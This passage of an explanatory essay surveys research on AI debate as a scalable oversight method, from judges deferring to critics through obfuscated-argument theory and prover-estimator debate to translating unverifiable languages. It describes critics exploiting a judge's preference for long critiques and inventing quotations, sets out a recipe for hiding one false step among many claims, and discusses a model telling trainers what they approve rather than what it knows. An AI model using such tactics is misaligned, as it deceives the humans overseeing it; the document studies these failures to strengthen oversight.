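Part of the improvement came from judges deferring to the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so the comparison is not exact. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to work through the solution themselves. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement added little or nothing.

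A judge who defers to a reliable critic becomes more accurate without checking any argument. Her only justification for the verdict is testimony from a source with a good track record. The gap recovered measure still counts her correct verdicts, so it can overstate how much of the critic's knowledge the argument conveyed.

### A critic that can tell but not convince

The Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems after training with debate, compared with 72.6% after training with the judge alone and 77.3% after training with the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. That 45% is based on the trained model's accuracy rather than the judge's, so it isn't comparable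 with the percentages from the reading test.

According to the team's account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, only the solver's first answer is used, and the critic and the rest of the debate are discarded. The user gets a somewhat better solver but no argument for its answers.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers trained the critic with the true answers in two ways. It learnt to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was its only task, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge, a weaker model, of the correct verdict.

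The judge may be at fault, since the researchers suspect it was stubborn or inconsistent. It also had to rule on the final answer, and a faulty derivation can still end in the right number. The judge might therefore have to solve the problem itself even after the critic had exposed a mistake. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critics won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques, and critics who faced a deliberately weakened judge often invented quotations. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error.

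More argument did help a very weak judge, which could not reason privately and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. This judge judged better when the solver could reply to the critic, and the solver's accuracy after training nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

All these debates were short and in ordinary prose. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to build argument trees, using the form of debate that Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed. One model, the prover, split a claim about a story into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gave the probability that each was true, and a stronger model checked the claims at the bottom of the tree. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training. In a sample debate, its estimates were close to 50% at every level, although it could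 read the story.

Guan and Hou used small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, and they don't think the failure refutes the theory. They didn't test obfuscated arguments either. Their prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim above them, so a judge who ruled correctly on a subclaim would have learned almost nothing about the original question. The people who debated physics could at least break a problem into relevant parts before they ran into difficulties.

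## When a long argument can be trusted, shown on a large composite number

Barnes and Christiano illustrated those difficulties by asking whether the number RSA-2048 is prime, a question that involves no physics or ambiguous wording. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly identified the primes, but a laptop can prove in seconds that they exist.

The proof uses a property of prime numbers. If *p* is a prime other than 2, then 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For example, 7 is prime, and 2⁶ is 64, which is one more than 9 × 7. But 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, which shows that 91 is not prime without using its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea. A composite number occasionally passes it, but a prime never fails, and for RSA-2048 the test takes only a few thousand multiplications.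 Finding the factors is so much harder that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it for numbers of this kind.

Suppose two debaters argue about RSA-2048. The honest one says that it is composite, because a primality test gave that result and there is a proof that the test is always right when it does. Her opponent says that it is prime. He picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*, and none between *X* and RSA-2048. His two claims can't both be true, but she can't tell the judge which is false. If she always could, she could keep halving the range that contains a factor, and she would factor RSA-2048 after about 2,000 halvings.

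As in the physics debates, he can make the same complaint about her proof, and checking a few steps is unlikely to show which of them is lying. If he splits the range into a trillion intervals, at most two of them contain a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect debate to fail on this example. The honest debater could point out that a mathematician would probably notice a mistake in the proof about the test, while nobody would notice a factor hidden in an interval. So if nobody raises a specific objection, that is evidence for the honest debater's argument but not for her opponent's. In the physics debates, it was much harder to tell these two kinds of argument apart.

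### Hiding one false step among a thousand

The trick also works without prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that seems 50% likely and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the debater's two claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

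A debater could try to prove that 91 is prime by claiming that a hidden coin shows heads and that, if it does, 91 is prime. No judge would accept the second claim, so the debater's statements have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a statement that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and typical of what an honest debater would say.

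### From exponentially long arguments to affordable ones

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with *n*, the length of the question. Polynomial growth, such as *n*², is usually manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is not. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

| Class | Problems in the class | Who can settle them |
|---|---|---|
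| P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time | The judge alone |
| NP | A computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right hint | The judge with one adviser |
| PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | A debate between debaters with unlimited computing power |
| NEXP | A computer can check a "yes" in exponential time, given a hint that may be exponentially long | The same debate with cross-examination |
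| MA | A computer that makes random choices can check a proof of polynomial length in polynomial time, with a small chance of error | A debate between debaters limited to polynomial time |

The early hope for debate came from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a trillion steps. One states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They then do the same with that half, and after about 40 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

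Barnes and Christiano later extended the result to NEXP by adding cross-examination, in which a debater's opponent can question separate copies of the debater. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they must already agree on the details of an argument too long for anyone to write down. This suggested that debate could establish any answer supported by an argument whose steps humans can understand, even if the argument is exponentially long.

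But these proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater with that much power would win the dispute about RSA-2048 by naming its factors. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only conclusions in MA, which roughly means that the honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument. A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start and then quote from each other's text. Barnes replied that she imagined running debate much like this, but that it would not get beyond MA.

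### A fixed number of human judgements

Even with that restriction, debate can save the judge much work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) consider a problem that a person could settle by checking *T* steps. One debater writes out all *T* steps, the other points to a step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is about 20 million for a million steps, while the number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the whole argument is written out and she can check every step.

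People don't always agree about a step in an argument. Suppose a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because its method is clearly flawed. The version of the protocol for such cases requires the debater to state what share of people would see the flaw, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with the debater's estimate.

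The number of people polled grows with the square of *K*, which measures how far small errors in these shares can change the final answer. *K* is small if the final answer is the average of many replies. It is large if the final answer is whether the number of "yes" replies is odd or even, because a single wrong reply reverses it. A constant number of judgements can still be large. When *K* is 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

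The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (zeros or ones) of the transcript that the judge must inspect. If a circuit of a million logical operations can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough, though writing the argument is harder than judging it.

### When the argument is too long to write

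Doubly-efficient debate requires an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. Writing one out is impractical if the model used a quick learned heuristic and the argument a person could check is as long as the training data. If the argument had one step for each of the 4.6 trillion tokens in OLMo's training text, a debater who wrote a million steps per second would need 53 days for a single answer.

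The argument from the extended Church–Turing thesis implies that the human version is only polynomially longer than the model's, but the thesis doesn't limit the polynomial's exponent. If the polynomial were *n*¹⁰⁰, a ten-step heuristic would become an argument of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows what the exponent is for the questions people ask models.

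The debaters would therefore need to use the short heuristic as a guide to the long argument and write out only the parts in dispute. If each claim has 100 subclaims and the tree has ten levels, the full argument has 10²⁰ leaves, but a debate that follows one path visits only ten claims below the top. However, the honest debater has to know which path leads to the flaw, and in the RSA-2048 example she doesn't.

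### Betting on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, builds the argument, and the other, Bob, only estimates probabilities. Alice has to find the places where Bob's estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The computer draws a random verdict using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
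2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The computer uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false verdicts on the subclaims, and works out the verdict on the current claim. If Alice said "too low", she gains that verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse. If she said "about right", she gains nothing.
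5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5.
6. At the bottom of the tree, Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the judge's verdict takes the place of the random one.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and rewards in later rounds have larger weights. For a tree with one level of subclaims, the weights might be 1/16 for the initial reward, 1/4 for the consistency check in step 4, and 1 for the judge's verdict.

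Suppose Alice falsely says that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that none contains a factor, though exactly one does. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives her answer a probability of 0%. He gives each range a 99% chance of having no factor and adds that exactly one range has one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the check. She then picks a range and says that 99% is too low. If the judge could inspect that range, she would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor was, and Bob is supposed to have the same abilities as Alice.

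Now suppose Alice truthfully says that most of 99 studies support a drug, when 66 of them do. Bob gives this a probability of 0%, which reduces his loss by 1/16. If he then estimates the individual studies honestly, the random verdict contradicts his 0% and he loses 1/4. To stay consistent, he must deny at least 17 of the 66 studies. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, his estimate for each of the 66 is off by about 26 percentage points. Alice picks one, the judge finds that it supports the drug, and Bob loses 0.26. In both cases, he loses more than he gained by lying.

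### Stability

If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, Bob would need to deny just one. He could spread that doubt across the studies so that each estimate was off by only 2%. With the same weights, he would save 1/16 and lose 0.02, so lying would benefit him even though Alice's claim was true and she had argued for it honestly.

The theorem therefore requires stability. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. With 66 supporting studies, ρ is about 4, so errors of 1 percentage point can change the conclusion's probability by at most about 4 percentage points. With 50 supporting studies, ρ is 50, and for a claim that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100.

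If an argument needs 100 steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. If instead exactly one step is wrong each time, but not always the same one, the argument always fails, even though each step can still be right 99% of the time. A majority vote works with much higher error rates. If 101 independent pieces of evidence are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

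Small errors can still grow from one level of the tree to the next. With ten levels and a ρ of 4, training needs roughly 4¹⁰ debates, or about a million, before it gives a useful signal. That is a lot, but far fewer than the roughly 10²⁰ leaves in the full tree if each claim has 99 subclaims.

Ordinary mathematical proofs don't meet the condition because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

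### What is proved and what is assumed

Under the theorem, Alice can guarantee herself a certain average reward against any Bob if she can split the problem into stable steps and answer every subclaim correctly. If she often gives wrong answers, some Bob can hold her average below that amount without needing vastly more computing power than she has. This second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the procedure reject a true answer, but it doesn't help Alice win with a false one.

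However, the theorem only proves that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, which nobody can do in practice because finding the truth would take exponential computing power. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. The limit on his size also includes a factor of 8 to the power of *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a single vote over 99 studies. A vote among three subclaims is more realistic, and it has a ρ of 1.5 if all three are true.

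The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the claims at the bottom of the tree. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, a reader asked what would happen if people always found cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Irving agreed that systematic errors like this are a serious problem, and said they can make even a complete search of the argument unsafe. He also said the guarantee would fail if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob, since she could hide things from him.

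If Alice makes an argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence, somebody has to establish that the pieces are independent, because the protocol doesn't check this. Stability was also hard to define correctly. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of their paper because the main theorem in the earlier version relied on a faulty definition.

### A simpler protocol, and a limit

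*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random to examine further, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion.

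Suppose Alice says that two thirds of a set of papers support her claim, but most of them do not. Then she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, and those are among the two thirds she counted as support. If Bob picks a paper at random from that two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a lie, even if he doesn't know which papers she lied about. With three levels of such votes, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 64. Over 191 debates, his chance of catching her at least once is at least 95%.

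This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the 2025 theorem covers only the average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice argues, so developers would have to retrain him several times for each change they made to Alice.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can consult human judgement but not see how that judgement is made. When every step has a sensitivity of ρ and the tree has *d* levels, reliably finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ judgements. For three levels of two-thirds votes, that is about 64. For three levels in which every claim needs all of its 100 subclaims, it is about a million, which is the number of leaves. Bob's method is a random search with well-chosen probabilities, and this limit agrees with Barnes and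 Christiano, who wrote in 2020 that people can trust an argument only where a random search would expose its flaws.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, uses a similar condition but no second debater. According to Li and colleagues, one of its methods works when a calculation gives the right result even if a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong, and this condition is a special case of stability.

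Under the new protocol, the false argument about RSA-2048 loses at once because it depends on every range being free of factors. But the honest argument depends on every step of its proof, so it also loses unless the judge can treat the proof as a single step by reading it or running it through Lean.

### Barnes's hopes and Irving's conditions

Barnes had made a similar criticism of the 2025 protocol. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praised the mathematics but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the paper's title was somewhat misleading and that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same.

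One of the two broad hopes she saw is that obfuscated arguments rarely arise in practice. This could be because her method for building them does not work for arbitrary claims, or because debaters usually have a compact and stable argument for what they know, apart from exceptions such as translation learnt without translated texts.

She also hopes for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would probably find a false one in the proof about the primality test. They have no such concepts for finding the range that contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept the honest argument about RSA-2048 despite its instability. It still wouldn't help with knowledge for which there is no argument that humans can understand.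 Li and colleagues' limit may not rule out such a protocol, since they leave open whether Bob could make better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes replied that an argument needs a combination of stability and compactness, which trade off against each other. The important factor is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is lying as the debate moves through the tree. Irving responded that for the 2025 protocol to establish a true answer, the argument must be stable and compact, and Alice must be able to answer its subclaims correctly. Without the last condition, the other two would be too easy to meet. Algebra offers ways to rewrite a problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might not know whether any of it was true.

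Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether most questions have stable arguments, and nobody seems to have measured how many meet all three conditions. In the same comments, Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest debater can present a different, valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau thought this would show how often debaters can find stable arguments for judgements of taste, but he wasn't sure what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

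## Translating a language nobody can check

Barnes's example of knowledge without a short, robust argument is translation learnt without translated texts. It matches a thought experiment that Christiano published in 2020. In it, people have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, which stands for a real alien language, but they have no translations between the two, and nobody speaks both. A developer trains a language model on a mixture of the two languages, and it becomes fluent in both.

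Such a model has plausibly learnt a lot about what Klingon expressions mean, because their meaning helps it predict the next word. It might have learnt that one phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small frog-like animal. Christiano asked how developers could train it to explain these things to an English speaker as well as it can. Ratings don't help, because a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two explanations is better. Existing methods for learning to translate from unmatched texts impressed Christiano, but as far as he knew, they worked only for translation and couldn't express uncertainty properly or explain a difficult phrase.

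### A debate about one word

Suppose one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it they have to agree on what the other words mean, which may be just as disputed. A branch of the argument tree can therefore lead from "qapla" to a second word and back to "qapla" without reaching a question that the judge can decide.

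Even without this circularity, the argument would be fragile. Suppose each passage favours "great success" by odds of 1.1 to 1, enough to move an undecided judge from 50% to about 52%. Fifty independent passages would then favour it by about 117 to 1. But a judge who misreads each passage slightly, so that it moves them to 48% instead, would become just as confident of the wrong answer. Random misreadings would partly cancel out, but a mistake about one common word could tilt many passages in the same direction.

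The model may also be unable to find the passages. A Spanish speaker can't list the conversations that taught her what a word suggests. Similarly, the model's sense of "qapla" is part of a very complex hypothesis about the whole language. The whole corpus supports that hypothesis, and the model may have no record of which passages shaped which part.

The Klingon model's translations are therefore harder to justify than the parcel company's engine forecasts, which have a track record. The model has a track record in predicting Klingon words but not in translating them, because nobody has ever confirmed that any of its translations was right.

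### Rival dictionaries

In the comments, a reader suggested that each debater write a complete Klingon–English dictionary. The judge would draw a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary was more helpful for understanding it. This tests the whole hypothesis at once, so nobody has to settle the meaning of "qapla" separately.

Christiano replied that this was close to his own idea, with three differences. First, a dictionary contains too little of what a speaker knows, and a person with a Spanish dictionary is still a mediocre translator, so he wanted a helper model that answers questions about meaning. Second, running many debates with a full dictionary in each would take too much computation, so the helper should learn alongside the language model. Third, "helped more" needed a standard, so he proposed measuring how well the judge predicts the next Klingon word with the help she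 is given.

The same reader suggested prompting the model to complete a text in which a translation would naturally appear. Christiano answered that the model would at best predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, so the method wouldn't extend what people can do.

Another reader proposed starting with a Klingon translation of the first part of an English text and training a translator to write a continuation to which the language model assigns a high probability. This might produce good translations, but the reader acknowledged that it wouldn't make the system explain itself. A continuation can also be natural Klingon but mean something different from the English.

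### Inaccessible information

Christiano treats the Klingon case as an instance of a wider problem. He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that reports what people can check also reports it. He calls all other information inaccessible. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say may contain detailed information about what she is thinking. Developers can compare its predictions with her words, but they can't check a report of her thoughts.

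Christiano worries that honest reporting may not carry over from questions people can check to those they can't, because two different policies fit the training equally well. A model could report what it has learnt about a word, or it could give whatever answer its trainers are most likely to approve. The two policies agree wherever the trainers know the truth, but may differ on Klingon. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which reconstructs his reasoning, explains that the second policy may be simpler for a network to learn, because it deals only with things people can verify. A later commenter on the Klingon case was more optimistic, expecting that training on pairs such as English and Chinese would help with other languages too.

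Scientific theories can also rest on little more than successful prediction. Christiano worries less about them, because they are usually simple, than about intuitions, such as a programmer's feeling that some code will be hard to maintain. Such an intuition may have a good track record even if nobody can state it briefly.

### Learning the prior

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, had proposed a possible way round the problem. The idea is to find a text that people can read and that does the same predictive work as the network's hidden hypothesis. A "prior" is a judgement of how plausible something is before seeing the data. Barnes calls a simplified version "imitative generalisation", because the model imitates the way people would generalise from what they had learnt. For Klingon, it would work roughly like this:

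1. Propose a text *z* that explains what Klingon words mean and how sentences work.
2. Ask people how plausible *z* is, before they consider the Klingon corpus.
3. Show people passages from the corpus, and ask what they would expect the next word to be if *z* were true.
4. Train models to imitate both kinds of answer, since people can't judge every passage for every proposed text.
5. Choose the text with the highest score.
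6. Give people this text and ask them to judge English translations. Train a translator on their judgements.

The formula for step 5 is

*z*\* = the *z* that maximises log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here *x* is a passage, *y* is the word that follows it, and the sum covers the whole corpus. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person with the text assigns to *y*.

Barnes uses photographs of dogs to illustrate why the prior is needed. If every husky in the training data stands on snow, the rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" and "a picture with a white lower half shows a husky" fit the data equally well. People find the first rule much more plausible, and it still works when a husky stands on grass.

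This small translation example uses 20 passages that contain "qapla" and three candidate texts. All the probabilities are invented, and the scores use base-10 logarithms.

| Text | Prior | Probability given to each actual next word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qapla" means great success | 0.1 | 0.30 | −11.5 |
| "Qapla" means minor success | 0.2 | 0.25 | −12.7 |
| A list of the 20 words that come next | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.99 | −80.1 |

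The first score is log 0.1 plus 20 times log 0.30, or −1 − 10.5. People found "minor success" twice as plausible in advance, but "great success" predicts the passages better, so it ends up ahead by about 19 to 1.

The third text is relevant to an objection from a reader of the Klingon post. If the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", a helper could hint that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the judge would predict the right word whether or not the hint explained the passage. In the example, the list allows almost perfect predictions without teaching anyone Klingon.

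The list loses only because its prior is so low. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible lists of 20, and before seeing the corpus nobody has a reason to expect this one. But a person who is asked how plausible the list is might say "one in a million", which sounds very sceptical. The list's score would then be −6.1, and it would win. To reject it, they would have to put its plausibility below about one in 230 billion.

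If the method worked, people could spot-check the result by drawing 100 new Klingon passages and testing whether readers predict the next word better with the text than without it. But this would be indirect evidence about translation, since readers might predict almost as well with a text that swapped the names of two similar fruits throughout.

### How long the text would be

In the simplest version, *z* is a few pages of background material. Writing down everything a fluent network has learnt about a language would take far more. Christiano thought the text might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the network, so he suggested that another model produce the parts a person needed. Two debaters could then argue about a passage by citing a few relevant entries.

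About a year later, he had largely moved away from this idea and expected *z* to reflect the structure of the original network. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving also thought that a likely endpoint was for *z* to be the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People can't read weights the way they read a grammar. Barnes had considered a network with written labels on its parts, but someone would have to show that the labels were right, which would require much of what explaining the computation requires. Barnes called the method the right sort of direction but said she had no version that seemed likely to work.

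Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger raised a more technical difficulty in 2022. A person may need only a few entries from the text to judge one Klingon passage, but she has to assess the whole text at once to judge Prior(*z*). If the text's statements were independent, small doubts about each would add up, as they do in a long argument.

The statements won't be independent, though, and their dependence is hard to describe. Irving imagined a model that produces statements from a smooth internal space, where a small step changes a sentence only slightly. For example, "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" becomes "A husky is a big, fluffy dog that's closely related to wolves". After many steps, the model reaches "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Neighbouring statements are almost certain to be true or false together, but the first and last are unrelated. There is no natural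 boundary between topics, so a judge can't sort the statements by topic and assess each topic alone.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that she can't reliably estimate the probability of a whole text from small groups of its statements. The claims that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a 50% chance of being true. Any two are both true 25% of the time, and so are all three. Changing the last claim to "2 or 3" leaves the probabilities for single claims and pairs the same, but all three can no longer be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore quote accurate figures for every pair of statements in support of a text that is certainly false.

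In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw two ways to remain safe. Estimates from small groups might be good enough that the remaining error fits within the safety margins. Otherwise, developers would need a way to make a model act only on knowledge that people can read.

### What a grammar book can teach

Linguists already write texts that resemble *z*, such as grammars and dictionaries, which are meant to let a stranger understand a language. *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues, tests whether a language model can translate with their help. The benchmark uses Kalamang, a Papuan language, because models had seen almost none of it. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. Kalamang has speakers, so researchers have reference translations to score against.

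A grammar book contains both explanations of the language and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which of the two helps a model translate by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts and scoring its translations of 100 sentences. They used chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters and words it shares with a reference translation.

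| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples, word list and 400 more examples | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more examples | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about 82% of the book, but adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this difference to vocabulary, because scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. When they reformatted the examples to include a word-by-word gloss, the difference shrank to 0.7 points.

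A small translation model, trained for an hour on the book's example sentences without any explanations, did about as well into Kalamang, scoring 34.2, but it scored only 28.6 into English. With Guarani, a language already in Gemini's training data, adding the whole book lowered the score for English-to-Guarani translation from 26.6 to 22.2.

Explanations may still be useful to people despite these results. Aycock and colleagues note that people usually learn such tasks better with explanations, and in learning the prior, people are supposed to use the text. But the method also needs models that imitate people using the text. A model that uses a book's examples but makes little use of its rules would imitate them poorly, and might choose the wrong *z*.

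The translated examples, which helped Gemini most, also exist only because somebody knew both languages. In the thought experiment, the Klingon model's developers would have no such examples. Even the English definitions in the word list come from people who could ask a speaker.

The experiment has limits. Gemini 1.5 Flash is far behind the models of 2026, which may use explanations better. The book describes Kalamang for linguists and wasn't written to teach it. None of the researchers speaks Kalamang, and they couldn't recruit proficient speakers to judge the translations. Another task, labelling each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function, was closer to grammar. Accuracy on it was 40.1% with the whole book, 45.4% with the examples alone, and 46.1% with the examples plus a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, so the list may have added very little.

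### Later tests on real languages

Kalamang becomes less suitable as an unseen language the longer researchers use it. *SIEVE* (2026), which tests a way of teaching models from written material, omits examples from the benchmark in case they leak into training data. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) moved the test to Kanuri. The researchers digitised a 373-page grammar themselves, which ensured the models they used hadn't trained on it, and extracted 2,001 translated sentences to use separately.

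*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) casts doubt on the Kalamang work, pointing out that translation into English is easier for a model because it knows English well enough to make a sensible sentence from the meanings of a few words. A judge who doesn't know the other language can't tell from that sentence whether the model understood the grammar or guessed who did what to whom.

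A model can make its reasoning easier to inspect. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gives a model dictionary entries, similar sentences with translations, and a passage from a grammar, and prompts it to reason about the language step by step before translating. If the steps are sound, a reader can check each one against the dictionary or the grammar and accept the translation on the linguist's authority, much as she trusts an encyclopaedia about George Brett. Klingon has no such linguist, and a dictionary written by the model would itself need justification.

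### How strong the counterexample is

The Klingon case is a strong counterexample to the hope that everything a model knows can be justified by a short or stable argument. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that some argument always exists. A vast hierarchy of assistants could in principle study the Klingon corpus as linguists would, by proposing meanings, testing them on passages and revising them. Nobody has shown that this would fail. But it might take as long as training the model did, and the model's knowledge might not help guide the work.

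The experiments with grammar books don't settle the question either, because they test whether a model can use a text written by someone who could consult speakers. Learning the prior instead requires a model that knows the language to produce a text for people who don't.

Nobody knows how common such knowledge is. In 2020, Christiano thought that most of what GPT knew came from some person. He expected the problem to grow as models learnt things that no person knew, by searching over plans or by writing code and seeing what worked. He also considered that models might not build up much important inaccessible knowledge, perhaps because people could justify most interesting conclusions by deduction. He doubted that this would last, but was unsure how soon it would fail or how serious the failure would be.

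Coverage can't be calculated directly in these cases, because nobody can count the model's correct answers. Researchers could get round this by using a language that has speakers, such as Finnish. They could train a model on Finnish and English with every translated text removed, then have people who know no Finnish judge its translations with its help. Once the judges had finished, bilingual speakers would identify the correct translations. The researchers could then count how many of these the judges had found good reason to accept.

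## Medical images that show a network what doctors had not seen

Because the answers are already in the patients' records, researchers can often count how many medical images a network reads correctly, which nobody can do for the Klingon model's translations. The count lets them show that a network is right without knowing why.

The best-known case concerns photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict traits such as age, blood pressure and sex. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs reveal a person's sex.

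The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a network rates a randomly chosen man's photograph as more likely to come from a man than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was the same for 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. About 90% of the first group were white, and 57% of the second were Hispanic.

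Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated this result. Later studies came close. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, for example, reports an AUC of 0.94 for a group that included Malay, Chinese and Indian patients.

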